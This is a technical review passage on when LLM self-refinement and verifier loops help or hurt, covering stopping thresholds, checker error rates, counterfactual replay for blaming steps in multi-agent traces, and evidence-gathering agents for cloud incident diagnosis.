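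The expected-gain rule beat five fixed repairs by 60.6 percentage points, but almost any approach that left most answers unchanged also beat them. The rule's lead over no repair was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 4.8, so it may not have helped at all.

The rule did better with estimated rates than with the true ones, which is also suspicious. The estimated false acceptance rate was too low by about 0.19, so approvals looked more convincing and the loop stopped sooner. That error happens to help in a setting where repair is harmful. When Wu and colleagues estimated the rates from labelled answers instead, the rule scored 0.690, slightly below the score with no repair.

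### Keeping the earlier answer unless a new one clearly wins

The expected-gain rule needs a checker whose error rates the program can estimate. Llama 3 8B, acting as checker in the altered setting, had a J of only 0.03, so its votes barely separated right answers from wrong ones. It rejected 60.9% of right answers, but the program estimated this rate at 7.7% and so treated rejections as strong evidence that an answer was wrong. The program therefore sent many right answers to a repairer that made 94% of them wrong, and the share of right answers fell from 0.803 to 0.223. More data didn't help, since an earlier estimate from 120 problems was closer to the truth than the one from 300.

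For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose a fallback, VRR-Guard, which uses no estimated rates. The program keeps the earlier answer unless a new one gets at least five more approvals out of eight. In the Llama setting, this raised the share of right answers from 0.223 to 0.793.

The margin is so large that an answer with four approvals can never be replaced, because a replacement would need nine votes and there are only eight. The fallback therefore replaces only answers with a majority of votes against them, and its results are always close to those of no repair. The next table compares it with the other rules in seven settings.

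| Setting | No repair | Five repairs | Expected gain | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.740 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 0.810 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.700 | 0.116 | 0.722 | 0.742 |
| GSM8K altered, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| GSM8K altered, Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.047 | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| GSM8K altered, Llama 3 8B | 0.803 | 0.057 | 0.223 | 0.793 |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 0.798 | 0.150 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
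| BFCL, single call | 0.812 | 0.372 | 0.782 | 0.810 |

In five of the seven settings, no rule beat leaving the first answer alone. In the one setting where repair worked well, the simple rule of five repairs was best, and the fallback achieved only about half of the available gain. Wu and colleagues chose the margin of five by trying every margin from zero to eight on these same seven settings, so the results in the last column are probably slightly too favorable.

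The expected-gain rule can work even when J is low. On BFCL, the checker's J was only 0.07, but the rule with estimated rates came within 0.3 points of the same rule with the true rates. Errors in the estimates matter only when they change the sign of the expected gain. The risk of this is greatest when the checker is poor and the gain is close to zero, so a team can't decide from J alone whether to trust the rule.

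For fault diagnosis, requiring a revised answer to beat the first by a large margin makes more sense on short traces than on long ones. If only a fifth of first diagnoses are right, this rule mostly preserves wrong answers.

### Why the highest score is often a lucky one

RAFFLES has no such margin and returns the candidate with the highest total, even if it leads by a single point. But a score reflects both the quality of the diagnosis and the evaluators' chance errors, so picking the highest score favours candidates that the evaluators happened to overrate.

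Suppose the judge proposes three equally good diagnoses that each deserve a total of 330, and evaluator error shifts each total with a standard deviation of 25 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest total will be about 351 on average, which is enough to pass RAFFLES' threshold even though the diagnoses have not improved. Error can also stop the loop early. Each diagnosis has a 21% chance of scoring above 350, and there is a 51% chance that at least one of the three will.

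Extra candidates can also displace a right answer. Suppose a right diagnosis would average 340 points and a wrong one 320, with the same random error in each total. The wrong diagnosis then gets the higher total 29% of the time. If the judge proposes two such wrong diagnoses, at least one of them outscores the right one 43% of the time. The evaluators are no less accurate than before, but the right diagnosis now has to outscore two alternatives instead of one.

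Wu and colleagues' results fit this account. In the Llama setting, choosing the answer with the most approvals, without requiring a margin, scored about 0.34, 45 points below the fallback. When the checker was better, the margin mattered much less and sometimes lowered the score by a few points.

A loop can reduce the problem by scoring its finalists again with evaluator calls that played no part in choosing them. This removes the advantage of a lucky first score, but it does not correct a mistake that the evaluators make every time they read the trace.

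### When the score measures the quality itself

The danger disappears if the score measures what the user wants. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu study this case with programming tasks in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026). The loop tests each version of the code and gives it a score between 0 and 1 for correctness, speed and memory use. Code that fails the tests gets 0. The loop keeps the best version so far, so another round can't make the result worse, and the only reason to stop is the cost of running more rounds.

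Each round costs c, and a final score of x is worth βx, where β sets how much the user cares about quality. Let V_k(x) be the value of having score x after k rounds under the best possible policy, and let x′ be the best score after one more round. Then

V_k(x) = max{βx, −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)]}.

The first option is to stop and take the value of the current code. The second is to run another round, which carries a penalty, and then make the best decision from there. Hammar and colleagues use this equation to work out the form of the best policy.

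In general, the best threshold could differ from round to round. They prove that a single threshold is optimal for every round if a higher current score never worsens the prospects for the next one, and if the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. Suppose the score is already high enough that another round isn't worth running. After that round the score would be at least as high, so a further round would be worth even less. Having more rounds available therefore doesn't change the decision. At the threshold, the expected improvement from one round, multiplied by β, equals c.

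To fit the thresholds, Hammar and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1 and GPT Codex Mini 5.1 for ten rounds on 50 tasks from the EffiBench benchmark. Each round cost between a quarter of a cent and one cent, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds. They used these runs to build a statistical model of how scores change from round to round, then ran simulations of it to find the threshold with the highest average value after costs. They tested the thresholds on 50 other tasks, with four values of β for each model. In all 12 combinations, the fitted threshold gave a higher average value after costs than any fixed number of rounds from one to six, and a higher one than an adaptive rule that learns which of eleven preset thresholds works best. The best fixed number changed with β, as expected, since a user who cares more about quality should pay for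 more rounds.

Only the treatment of cost carries over to diagnosis. RAFFLES also keeps its highest-scoring diagnosis, but the score is the evaluators' opinion, and a worse diagnosis can get a higher score. If a round is worth running only when it raises the chance of a right answer by at least τ, the expected-gain rule becomes to revise only while b is below (a − τ) / (a + d).

One round on a long trace costs about $0.24. If a correct diagnosis saves an engineer five minutes of a ten-minute reading, it is worth about $4.17 at $50 an hour. τ is then roughly 0.06, so a round has to add almost six percentage points to justify its cost. With a = 0.3 and d = 0.1, this lowers the break-even belief from 0.75 to about 0.6. Model calls cost little in absolute terms, but most extra rounds also bring little benefit.

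### A stricter threshold can lower accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested confidence thresholds with SVR, the model described above. At each turn, SVR gives an answer, a verdict of correct, incorrect or unsure, and a confidence between 0 and 1. It revises its answer until the verdict is "correct" and the confidence reaches the threshold, or until it has used ten turns, and then returns its latest answer. During training, the model earned rewards for right answers and for confidence that matched them, but it gets no outside feedback in use.

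The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks. The wrong early stop rate is the share of all problems on which the loop stopped before turn ten with a wrong answer.

| Confidence threshold | Accuracy | Average turns | Wrong early stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.542 | 2.99 | 30.6% |
| 0.65 | 0.537 | 2.85 | 33.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.539 | 2.91 | 31.2% |
| 0.85 | 0.563 | 2.99 | 29.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.519 | 3.15 | 31.2% |
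| 0.95 | 0.534 | 2.97 | 31.0% |

Raising the confidence threshold for stopping from 0.85 to 0.90 lowered accuracy from 0.563 to 0.519, used more turns and slightly increased the number of times the loop stopped early on a wrong answer. This is probably because a right answer with a stated confidence of 0.87 no longer passes, so the model revises it and may replace it with a wrong answer that it states more confidently.

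The size of the drop is much less certain. The average weights each benchmark equally, and AIME26 has only 30 problems. The model solved six of these at 0.85 and one at 0.90, which accounts for more than half of the overall fall. Random variation between runs must also have played a part, because the average number of turns fell between 0.90 and 0.95. A higher threshold should only have made runs longer, since the threshold doesn't appear in the model's input and the model always chose its most probable next token. Still, accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks between 0.85 and 0.90, which is reasonable evidence that a stricter threshold isn't automatically safer. There is little reason to think that 0.85 is a special value.

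The threshold still beat any fixed number of turns by a wide margin. The best fixed number gave an accuracy of 0.450, compared with 0.563 for stopping at 0.85. The verdict and the confidence also worked better together than separately. A version that stopped on the verdict alone scored 0.529, and one that stopped on confidence alone scored 0.482 and used twice as many turns. (Chen and colleagues retrained the model for each version.)

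Even at a threshold of 0.85, about a third of the early stops were wrong. The same model, trained on competition mathematics, made wrong early stops on 23.2% of the problems in MATH-500 and 53.3% of those in MinervaMath, another mathematics benchmark. A team that had set its threshold using MATH-500 would have had no warning of the higher rate on MinervaMath.

### When every rule loses to a single pass

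Finding an object in a picture is in some ways closer to fault diagnosis than mathematics is, because the model has to locate one thing among many and has no easy way to check the result. In *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026), Tripathy and Krishnan gave a model a description such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left" and asked it to draw a box around the object. In each of two further rounds, the program drew the model's latest box on the picture, showed it to the model, and asked for a correction.

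They trained Qwen3-VL 4B for this task, first on written examples of corrections and then also with reinforcement learning. They tested both versions on 505 pictures and counted a box as right if its overlap with the correct box was at least half of the two boxes' combined area. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Rule | Trained on examples | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 79.6 | 79.4 |
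| Always take the last box | 64.0 | 73.9 |
| Stop when two boxes nearly coincide | 64.4 | 75.6 |
| Stop when the box moves very little | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Stop at a confidence of 0.5 | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| Stop at a confidence of 0.9 | 66.7 | 74.7 |
| Take the box with the highest confidence | 72.3 | 76.2 |
| Take the best box, using the answer key | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Every stopping rule that a real user could apply did worse than the single pass, and the stricter confidence threshold again did worse than the looser one. The program measured confidence by asking the model whether each box was correct and recording the probability of "yes". This probability correlated only at about 0.22 with how well the box fitted. It averaged about 0.40 even on correct boxes, so a threshold of 0.5 sent many good boxes back for revision.

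An earlier version of the paper reported that the method beat the single pass by 2.4 points, but that figure came from the last row of the table, which requires the answer key to choose the box. Tripathy and Krishnan corrected this and now recommend that researchers report three figures together: the single pass, the best stopping rule that works without labels, and the best result possible with labels. The difference between the first two is the gain a user would get. The third is useful only as an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve, and here that limit was low.

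In another test, the model received the picture with the correct box drawn on it before revising, and its next box barely improved. A better stopping rule couldn't have fixed this loop, because the model made so little use of the feedback.

This result probably applies more to easy diagnoses than to hard ones. The model started with almost 80% of its boxes right, so it had many right answers that revision could make wrong. Among the fifth of pictures where its first box was poor, the version trained on examples improved the box 39% of the time and made it worse 13% of the time, although most of the improved boxes were still wrong. Judges on long traces start with much lower accuracy, closer to that group's.

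### Learning when to stop, and stopping on evidence

A program can also learn from past runs when to stop. In *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement* (2026), Jin, Tanno and colleagues trained a small network of about 211,000 parameters to choose whether to accept a mathematics answer, recheck the reasoning or try a different approach. The network bases this choice on how sharply peaked the language model's token probabilities were throughout the solution. Their system, CoRefine, made about 2.7 attempts per problem on average.

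They emphasise that the network's decisions to halt were right 92.6% of the time. That figure comes from a version that explores several attempts in parallel. It covers only the 94 of 120 problems on which at least half of the network's decisions were to halt, 87 of which were solved correctly. On all 111 problems where this version stopped early, 83.8% of its answers were right, compared with about 74% for a single attempt by the same model. The 120 problems appear to be the complete sets from four competitions, and the training data came from 30% of those problems.

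Learned stopping assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. CoRefine also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Relying on early confidence is risky, because CoRefine found that wrong solutions began with slightly higher confidence than right ones in both models tested. The right ones had clearly higher confidence only in the last third.

A loop can record confidence without using it to decide when to stop. *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that plays a family member in a simulated household and tests how the other characters behave. To check whether a character keeps its promises, the judge first has to get it to make one. After each attempt, the judge gives a provisional verdict, its confidence and a signal to stop or continue. The program only logs the confidence. The judge stops when the character's recorded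 words and actions support a verdict under set rules, or when the session's time runs out. It can also report that the evidence is insufficient.

This judge reached a pass or fail verdict in 92% of evaluations and agreed with human labels 70% of the time. A model that only read logs reached a verdict in 56% of evaluations and agreed with the labels 33% of the time. Most of that difference presumably comes from the judge's ability to create the situations it needs, though Ryu and colleagues didn't compare their stopping rule with a confidence threshold.

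The idea still suits diagnosis. Before accepting step 2 of the museum run, a loop could require an evaluator to search the later steps for newer prices and list what it found. A score of 90 would then not be enough if the evaluator had never looked at step 4.

### Setting a threshold from labelled cases

A team that wants a confidence threshold for its own diagnosis loop can measure the expected gain directly. It needs traces from its own system with labelled faults, and it should set some of them aside for a final test. It should run the rest for the full number of rounds with early stopping off, saving each candidate and its total. If the loop stops early, the team can't tell how another round would have changed the accepted answers.

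The team then groups the first candidates by total and counts how many were right before and after one more round. Here is an invented result for 200 traces.

| Total in round 1 | Traces | Right after round 1 | Right after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 250 | 40 | 4 | 10 |
| 250–299 | 50 | 12 | 17 |
| 300–349 | 60 | 27 | 27 |
| 350 or more | 50 | 32 | 27 |

A single pass gets 75 traces right, and two rounds for every trace get 81. Stopping at 350 gets 86, because the loop keeps the 32 right answers in the top group and gains 11 in the two lowest groups. Stopping at 300 also gets 86 but saves a second round on 60 traces, so 300 is the better threshold. Because this method measures the change in each group separately, it doesn't need calibrated scores or a single repair rate for all traces.

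The counts must be based on the candidate the loop would return. If the loop keeps the candidate with the highest total, "right after round 2" should refer to that candidate, not the latest one. The team can repeat the count for round 3, although fewer traces will still be running by then.

Small samples are the main difficulty. If six answers in the third group became right and six became wrong, the net change would be zero with a standard error of about 3.5 traces, so a modest gain or loss in that group would be undetectable. Wide groups are therefore better than narrow ones. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 labelled pairs of answers from before and after a repair, but software could check those answers, so the pairs took little work to label. The Who&When annotators needed half an hour per trace, and at that rate 200 traces would take about 100 hours.

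Before choosing a threshold, the team should compare the total scores of right and wrong diagnoses. If the scores look alike, no threshold will help, and the team will have to choose between a single pass and a fixed number of rounds.

The last step is to compare the chosen threshold with a single pass and with a fixed number of rounds, using the traces set aside at the start. The useful figures are how many of the single pass's wrong diagnoses the loop corrected and how many of its correct ones the loop made wrong. If the loop corrected ten and made four wrong out of 100, the net gain is six with a standard error of nearly four, which is encouraging but not conclusive. The team should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the judge, the evaluators, their prompts or the kind of task its agents perform, because any of these can change the break-even point.

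## What changes when checkers can gather new evidence?

A RAFFLES evaluator can't determine whether an undated price list is current, however often it rereads the museum trace, but a checker that opens the museum's website could check this in seconds.

A little probability makes the difference exact. Let F be the faulty step, T the trace, and V the verdict of a checker that reads only the trace. Once T is fixed, V depends only on how the model happens to read it, so

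P(F | T, V) = P(F | T).

A judge's verdict adds no evidence to the trace it is based on. Judges are far from perfect readers, so a checker that rereads the trace can still correct their reading mistakes, for instance by noticing a message at step 4 that the judge skipped. But when the trace lacks the deciding fact, the checker has to query a log or database, run a test, or replay the task with one step changed.

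New evidence is also less likely to repeat the judge's errors. One approval from the checker described earlier raised the probability of a right diagnosis from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second approval that copied the first added nothing. If an independent query also supports the diagnosis, and such queries give the wrong result 10% of the time whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, the probability rises to 0.96.

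Gathering new evidence takes time, requires access and carries risk. A query may need permission to read private data, and the answer may have changed since the failure (the museum could have raised its prices again). A replay has to rerun the remaining steps of the task and may send the same e-mail twice. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that engineers usually have to reproduce a failure before they can debug it, which is hard in production systems when only an unusual event exposes the bug.

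### Replaying a run with one step changed

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) takes the strict position that reading and reasoning about what would have happened isn't enough. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already built a system that executes counterfactuals automatically to label failed runs from six multi-agent frameworks.

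For each failed run, an analyser model receives the trace, any error messages from tools, and the correct answer to the task. It starts at step 0 and proposes a small correction meant to fix a local error in that step without giving away the solution. The program substitutes the correction and simulates all the later steps again. If the new run succeeds, the search ends and that step becomes the label. Otherwise, the program goes back to the original run and tries the next step.

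Suppose the planning agent in the museum run writes down three visitors instead of four at step 5. The program first tries corrections to steps 0 to 4, but each time the planner miscounts again and the run fails. At step 5 the analyser changes three to four, and the team reports the right total.

But the planner might not miscount again. Changing an early step that wasn't at fault reruns all the later steps, giving each later agent another chance to get its step right. If 5% of reruns succeed by luck and the real fault is at step 10, there is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten earlier replays succeeds and stops the search too early. For a fault at step 20, the chance is 64%. The search can also move past the real fault if the analyser corrects the right step but a later agent makes a new mistake. The published algorithm runs each correction once. Running it several times and subtracting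 the success rate of unchanged reruns, as Canale and Soulis did, would reduce both kinds of error but multiply the computation needed.

Another weakness is that the analyser has access to the correct answer. A reminder at step 0 that the family has four members doesn't reveal the total, but it would probably prevent the error at step 5. The program would then label step 0 as the faulty step, even though nothing went wrong there.

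*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the newly generated later steps as a confound. Instead of correcting a step, its software has the agent choose that step again under the same conditions and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. In an invented example, the planner miscounts in 60% of runs and nothing else goes wrong. Restarting the failed run at step 2, 3, 4 or 5 gives a 40% success rate. Restarting it at step 6 gives 0%, because the wrong headcount is already in place. The drop in success rate between steps 5 and 6 shows that the fault is at step 5, so the gain from restarting at step 2 is not evidence that step 2 was at fault.

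The same software estimates Shapley values, which divide responsibility among causes that interact. The method averages the effect of each correction over every possible order of making the corrections. If the museum team uses both old prices and a wrong headcount, the first correction adds nothing and the second makes the run succeed, so each fault gets half the blame. This is a sensible result, whereas the single-step definition finds no decisive fault in this case. The validation used synthetic cases with known causes, so it is unclear how accurate the estimates are for real agents.

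Researchers can also avoid searching for a fault by creating one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues corrupt a step in a successful run and keep the altered run if it fails. *Who&When Pro* (2026) does this on a larger scale, with 12,326 failures across 26 benchmarks, and exactly replays the successful steps before the inserted fault. The label is then fairly reliable, although a later agent could still have failed for an unrelated reason.

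Replay doesn't have to happen during diagnosis. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used their more than 2,000 labelled runs to train an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a new trace and identifies the faulty step in a single pass. They report that it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on Who&When by up to 18.18%. When two existing multi-agent systems received the model's feedback, their task performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2%, which is a more interesting result because it doesn't depend on human labels. Some of that gain may have come simply from trying again.

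### Running the whole task again

FAMAS, the system described in *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (Ge, Xie and colleagues, 2025), runs the failed task 20 more times from the beginning, without changing any step, and looks for actions associated with failure. This method comes from spectrum-based fault localisation, a debugging technique that ranks parts of a program by how often failing tests execute them.

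Agents describe the same action in different words, so a language model first converts each log into entries consisting of an agent, an action and the resulting state, and groups the equivalent ones. Let n_f be the number of failed runs that contain an action, n_s the number of successful runs that contain it, and N_f the total number of failed runs. The basic score is

½ [n_f / N_f + n_f / (n_f + n_s)].

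The score is high when most failed runs include the action and most runs that include the action fail. In an invented set of 21 museum runs, 14 failed.

| Action | Failed runs with it | Successful runs with it | Basic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the museum's website | 14 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Writes down three visitors | 12 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Reports a total that is too low | 14 | 0 | 1.00 |

The wrong headcount correctly ranks above the harmless website visit, but the wrong total ranks above both, even though it is only a symptom. Counting can't distinguish a cause from a consequence that always follows it, so these reruns provide weaker new evidence than a replay with one step changed.

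FAMAS also multiplies the basic score by three factors. By far the largest is based on how often an action occurs in the original failed trace. At the published settings, it multiplies the score by about 7.6 for an action that occurs twice and about 11.4 for one that occurs three times. The other two factors together can multiply a score by four at most. FAMAS therefore heavily favours actions the agents repeated, and counting those repetitions requires no reruns.

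The full formula found the faulty action in 54 of the 184 Who&When traces, compared with 39 for the basic score. Most of the gain came from long traces, where the count rose from 14 to 24. With five reruns instead of 20, the full formula still found 46 on average. Ge and colleagues didn't test it without reruns, which would show how much the new evidence contributes.

They report that a variant whose formula relies on successful runs found only four faults, which they attribute to tasks that never succeeded. If so, many of the reruns produced no successes to compare with the failures.

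FAMAS found the fault in 24 long traces, while RAFFLES found at most 21 in any published run. However, FAMAS identifies a kind of action, which may occur at several steps. In one of the paper's examples, an agent makes the same poor web search at steps 3 and 21, and naming the search counts as correct. On the short traces, FAMAS found 30 faults and RAFFLES with Claude Sonnet 4 found 65. FAMAS also took 38 minutes per short trace and more than four hours per long one, which could be worthwhile for a recurring failure but hardly for a one-off.

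### Searching a trace that is too long to read

*SAFARI*, Capital One's later design, gives the model search tools and short-term memory, so it can use each finding to decide where to look next instead of loading the whole trace. In the museum run, it might start from the low total, search for the prices, record that they were current from step 4, and then look for where the headcount first appears.

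Such a model gathers evidence from the existing record without adding to it, so it would still fail on an undated price list. The search only changes which passages the model has in front of it when it decides. That selection matters because more context isn't always enough. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) argues that a larger context window doesn't necessarily make a long log easier to analyse. The deciding facts may be scattered across distant steps or hard to pick out from the material in between.

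*SAFARI* reports a 20% improvement over the best earlier results on Who&When with a budget of one million tokens, and a 19% improvement on part of the TRAIL benchmark with a budget of 25,000. Starting from 28%, a 20% improvement could mean 34% if the gain is relative, or 48% if it is in percentage points. The TRAIL result is more impressive because of its smaller budget. TRAIL's traces average hundreds of thousands of tokens, so if the budget covers everything the model reads, the model saw less than a tenth of a typical trace.

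The system also kept a precision of 0.58 when the fault lay at five times the length of the model's context window, where a checker that has to load the whole log can't work. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, so it doesn't measure how many faults the system missed.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes Sauron, a system that examines a trace through queries that each return a limited amount of text. On the same part of TRAIL, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron's accuracy at locating errors was 0.18 higher than the best rival's, which read the trace in one or two calls. Sauron cost two to three times as much, because ruling out a type of error can require going through the entire trace. But with the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, it still beat both rivals running on Sol, at about half their cost.

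A test on 860 other criteria compared searching the trace with reading all of it, within the same system. Giving the model the whole trace tripled the cost and raised its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of errors found, by only 0.01, so searching seems to lose very little. Luo and colleagues' CoLFA saved tokens in a similar way.

### Reasoning failures in cloud diagnosis

A model diagnosing a fault in a running computer system can consult performance measurements, logs and records of calls between services, in addition to a transcript. The January 2026 study *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* examined how well models reason with such evidence. It ran 48,000 simulated failure scenarios based on 300 faults in two cloud applications, using six open-weight models with 3 to 104 billion parameters.

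Each model received a set of alerts and had to propose three ranked causes, each with a location, a type of fault, and the path the fault took as it spread. In the single-pass baseline, the model also received a complete map of the system, but in the two agent workflows, ReAct and Plan-and-Execute, it had to explore the map with tools. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, while in Plan-and-Execute it makes a plan first and adjusts it after each step.

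The tools could return only information that the model already received in the single pass. The study therefore tests active reading of a fixed record, and its results are a reason for caution. The table shows how often one of the three proposals from Qwen 3 32B, the best model overall, had both the right location and the right type.

| Workflow | Easier system | Harder system |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 36% | 7.4% |
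| ReAct | 35% | 8.8% |
| Plan-and-Execute | 30% | 6.1% |

Small models did far worse with the workflows. On the easier system, Llama 3.2, the smallest, had the right location among its three proposals 31% of the time in a single pass and 5% with Plan-and-Execute. The workflows helped some models propose paths that exist on the map, though not necessarily the path the fault took. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of proposed paths that exist rose from 61% to 78%.

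More evidence didn't always help either. Removing the measurements usually made the models 7 to 15 points less accurate at locating the fault, but removing the alerts about calls between services often improved the diagnosis. Those alerts were numerous and noisy and drew the models' attention away from other connections, so a checker with access to all the evidence still needs some way to choose what to examine.

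The researchers listed 16 kinds of reasoning failure and had GPT-5 look for them in 3,073 of the diagnoses. Two of them reviewed 30 of these, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper sorts the failures into general, procedural and domain-specific types, and the table regroups them by what a critic would need to catch them.

| What the critic needs | Reasoning failures |
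|---|---|
| The written reasoning alone | Fixing on one hypothesis too soon; repetition without progress; excessive speculation; contradicting itself; invalid inference; arithmetic error |
| Also the alerts, tool results and map | Invented evidence; not updating a belief; treating simulated tool output as real; wrong order of events; unsupported causal link; arbitrary choice of evidence; insufficient evidence; blaming one copy of a service without specific evidence |
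| Often also expert knowledge or a new test | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that shows the symptom |

Four failures were the clearest signs of a wrong diagnosis: settling on one hypothesis too soon, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and failing to update a belief. When any of these was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 15 percentage points less likely, a relative drop of at least 45%.

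Even a critic that can't run tests could catch the first two from the text alone and the others by comparing the text with evidence the model already had. But a difficult fault may cause both the stalling and the wrong answer, and then pointing out the stalling won't produce the right answer. In earlier experiments on unaided self-correction, too, doubting an answer did not necessarily lead to a better one.

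Two other failures, insufficient evidence and blaming the component that shows the symptom, were more common when one of the three proposals was correct. The researchers attribute this to the requirement to give three proposals, which leads a model with one good idea to pad the list with weak ones. A critic that rejected the whole diagnosis because of the weak proposals would also reject the correct one.

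*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) also finds that effort and accuracy are only weakly related in agents that query cloud data. Within a given framework, failed diagnoses took more rounds than successful ones. The successful runs based each round on retrieved evidence, while the others drifted away from the fault or ignored decisive clues. Hard faults take longer to diagnose, so the extra rounds may not have reduced accuracy, but they clearly did not make up for looking in the wrong place.

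### Choosing a cause from collected evidence

SREGym's researchers, who work with a test environment that plants faults in running applications, divided the work very differently by using Jev, a model that writes no text and only selects from the options it receives. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) tested Jev on 11 kinds of decision that agents make. Jev picked the right tool from 50 similar ones 98% of the time when only one was correct, but did no better than chance at choosing which language model should handle a task.

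In SREGym's first study, a language-model agent diagnosed and repaired the faults. Jev ranked the tests the agent proposed and reviewed its evidence before the agent submitted a diagnosis. The review resembles what a RAFFLES evaluator does, but ranking the tests goes further because it affects what evidence the agent will have.

For the second study, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, removed the agent. A program reads the system's state, recent logs and resource use, then summarizes each component. Jev selects the likely source of the fault. The program collects more detail about that component and numbers the findings. Jev then classifies the component as the origin, a victim or unrelated, and selects the finding that best supports its answer. If the component is a victim, the program follows its dependencies. If the evidence doesn't support the hypothesis, the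 program examines another candidate.

In one case, a web server kept running out of memory. Its template specified a limit of 256 mebibytes, but the running copy's limit was only 16. The program found this mismatch and a configuration rule that can rewrite such limits when a copy starts. Jev selected the server as the origin and the mismatch as the key evidence, and the program named the rule as the cause. All five attempts to diagnose this fault passed.

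GPT-6 Astra graded five attempts at diagnosing each of 21 faults against a nine-question rubric, and passed 80 of the 105 diagnoses (76.2%). A diagnosis took a median of 14.6 seconds, of which Jev used about half a second. Jev cost an estimated $0.15 for all 105.

Su and colleagues found that every fault either passed all five times or failed all five times. The effective sample is therefore closer to 21 faults than to 105 diagnoses, and the standard error is about nine percentage points. The result also shows that repetition helps little when the process always collects the same evidence and interprets it the same way. A majority vote over five attempts would not have changed the outcome for any of the five faults that failed.

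Su and colleagues acknowledge that the collecting program did a substantial part of the diagnosis. Somebody had to write code that compares a running copy with its template, and once the summary includes that comparison, the remaining choice is fairly easy. A fault that shows up only where the program doesn't look would be much harder to diagnose. The pipeline also ran no experiment to test its inference that the rule had changed the memory limit. Disabling the rule in a test copy would have shown whether the limit went back to 256. In Bi and colleagues' JustDiag!, models check specific claims against measurements, which gives them more chance of finding faults nobody expected but takes minutes per case.

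### Who acts on the diagnosis

A checker with access to a live system could do damage as well as find faults. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026), a report from the team behind Amazon's AI coding assistant Kiro, describes how the team handles this risk by separating investigation from action. Its agent investigates alarms with read-only access to the company's cloud accounts, and reading makes up 96.9% of its tool calls. Each claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer can check the evidence without repeating the investigation.

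One alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. According to the report, the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but its diagnosis still left two possibilities, a software bug or a problem with scaling capacity. The engineer on call read the brief and decided whether to escalate the incident or address the bug.

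When a judgement is ambiguous, the system sends the question to models from three providers at the same time. If their answers differ, it gathers more evidence, and a query can settle the disagreement. In RAFFLES, when the evaluators object to the judge's answer, the judge has to reconsider the same trace.

Somarouthu also describes an alarm that looked like a shortage of capacity across a whole model. The agent matched each error to its routing record and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated sections, while the other sections had none. It then checked the remaining explanation, uneven quotas, and found a hidden bug in another system. Rereading the original alarm would not have revealed that bug. The team chose which incidents to publish, however, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it is right.

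Leaving the decision to an engineer also fits the experience of Anthropic's reliability staff. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (Palcuie, 2026) describes Claude as excellent at going through logs but prone to mistaking correlation for causation when looking for a root cause. Read-only access makes that mistake harder to catch, because the most direct test of a suspected cause is to change it and see whether the failure stops.
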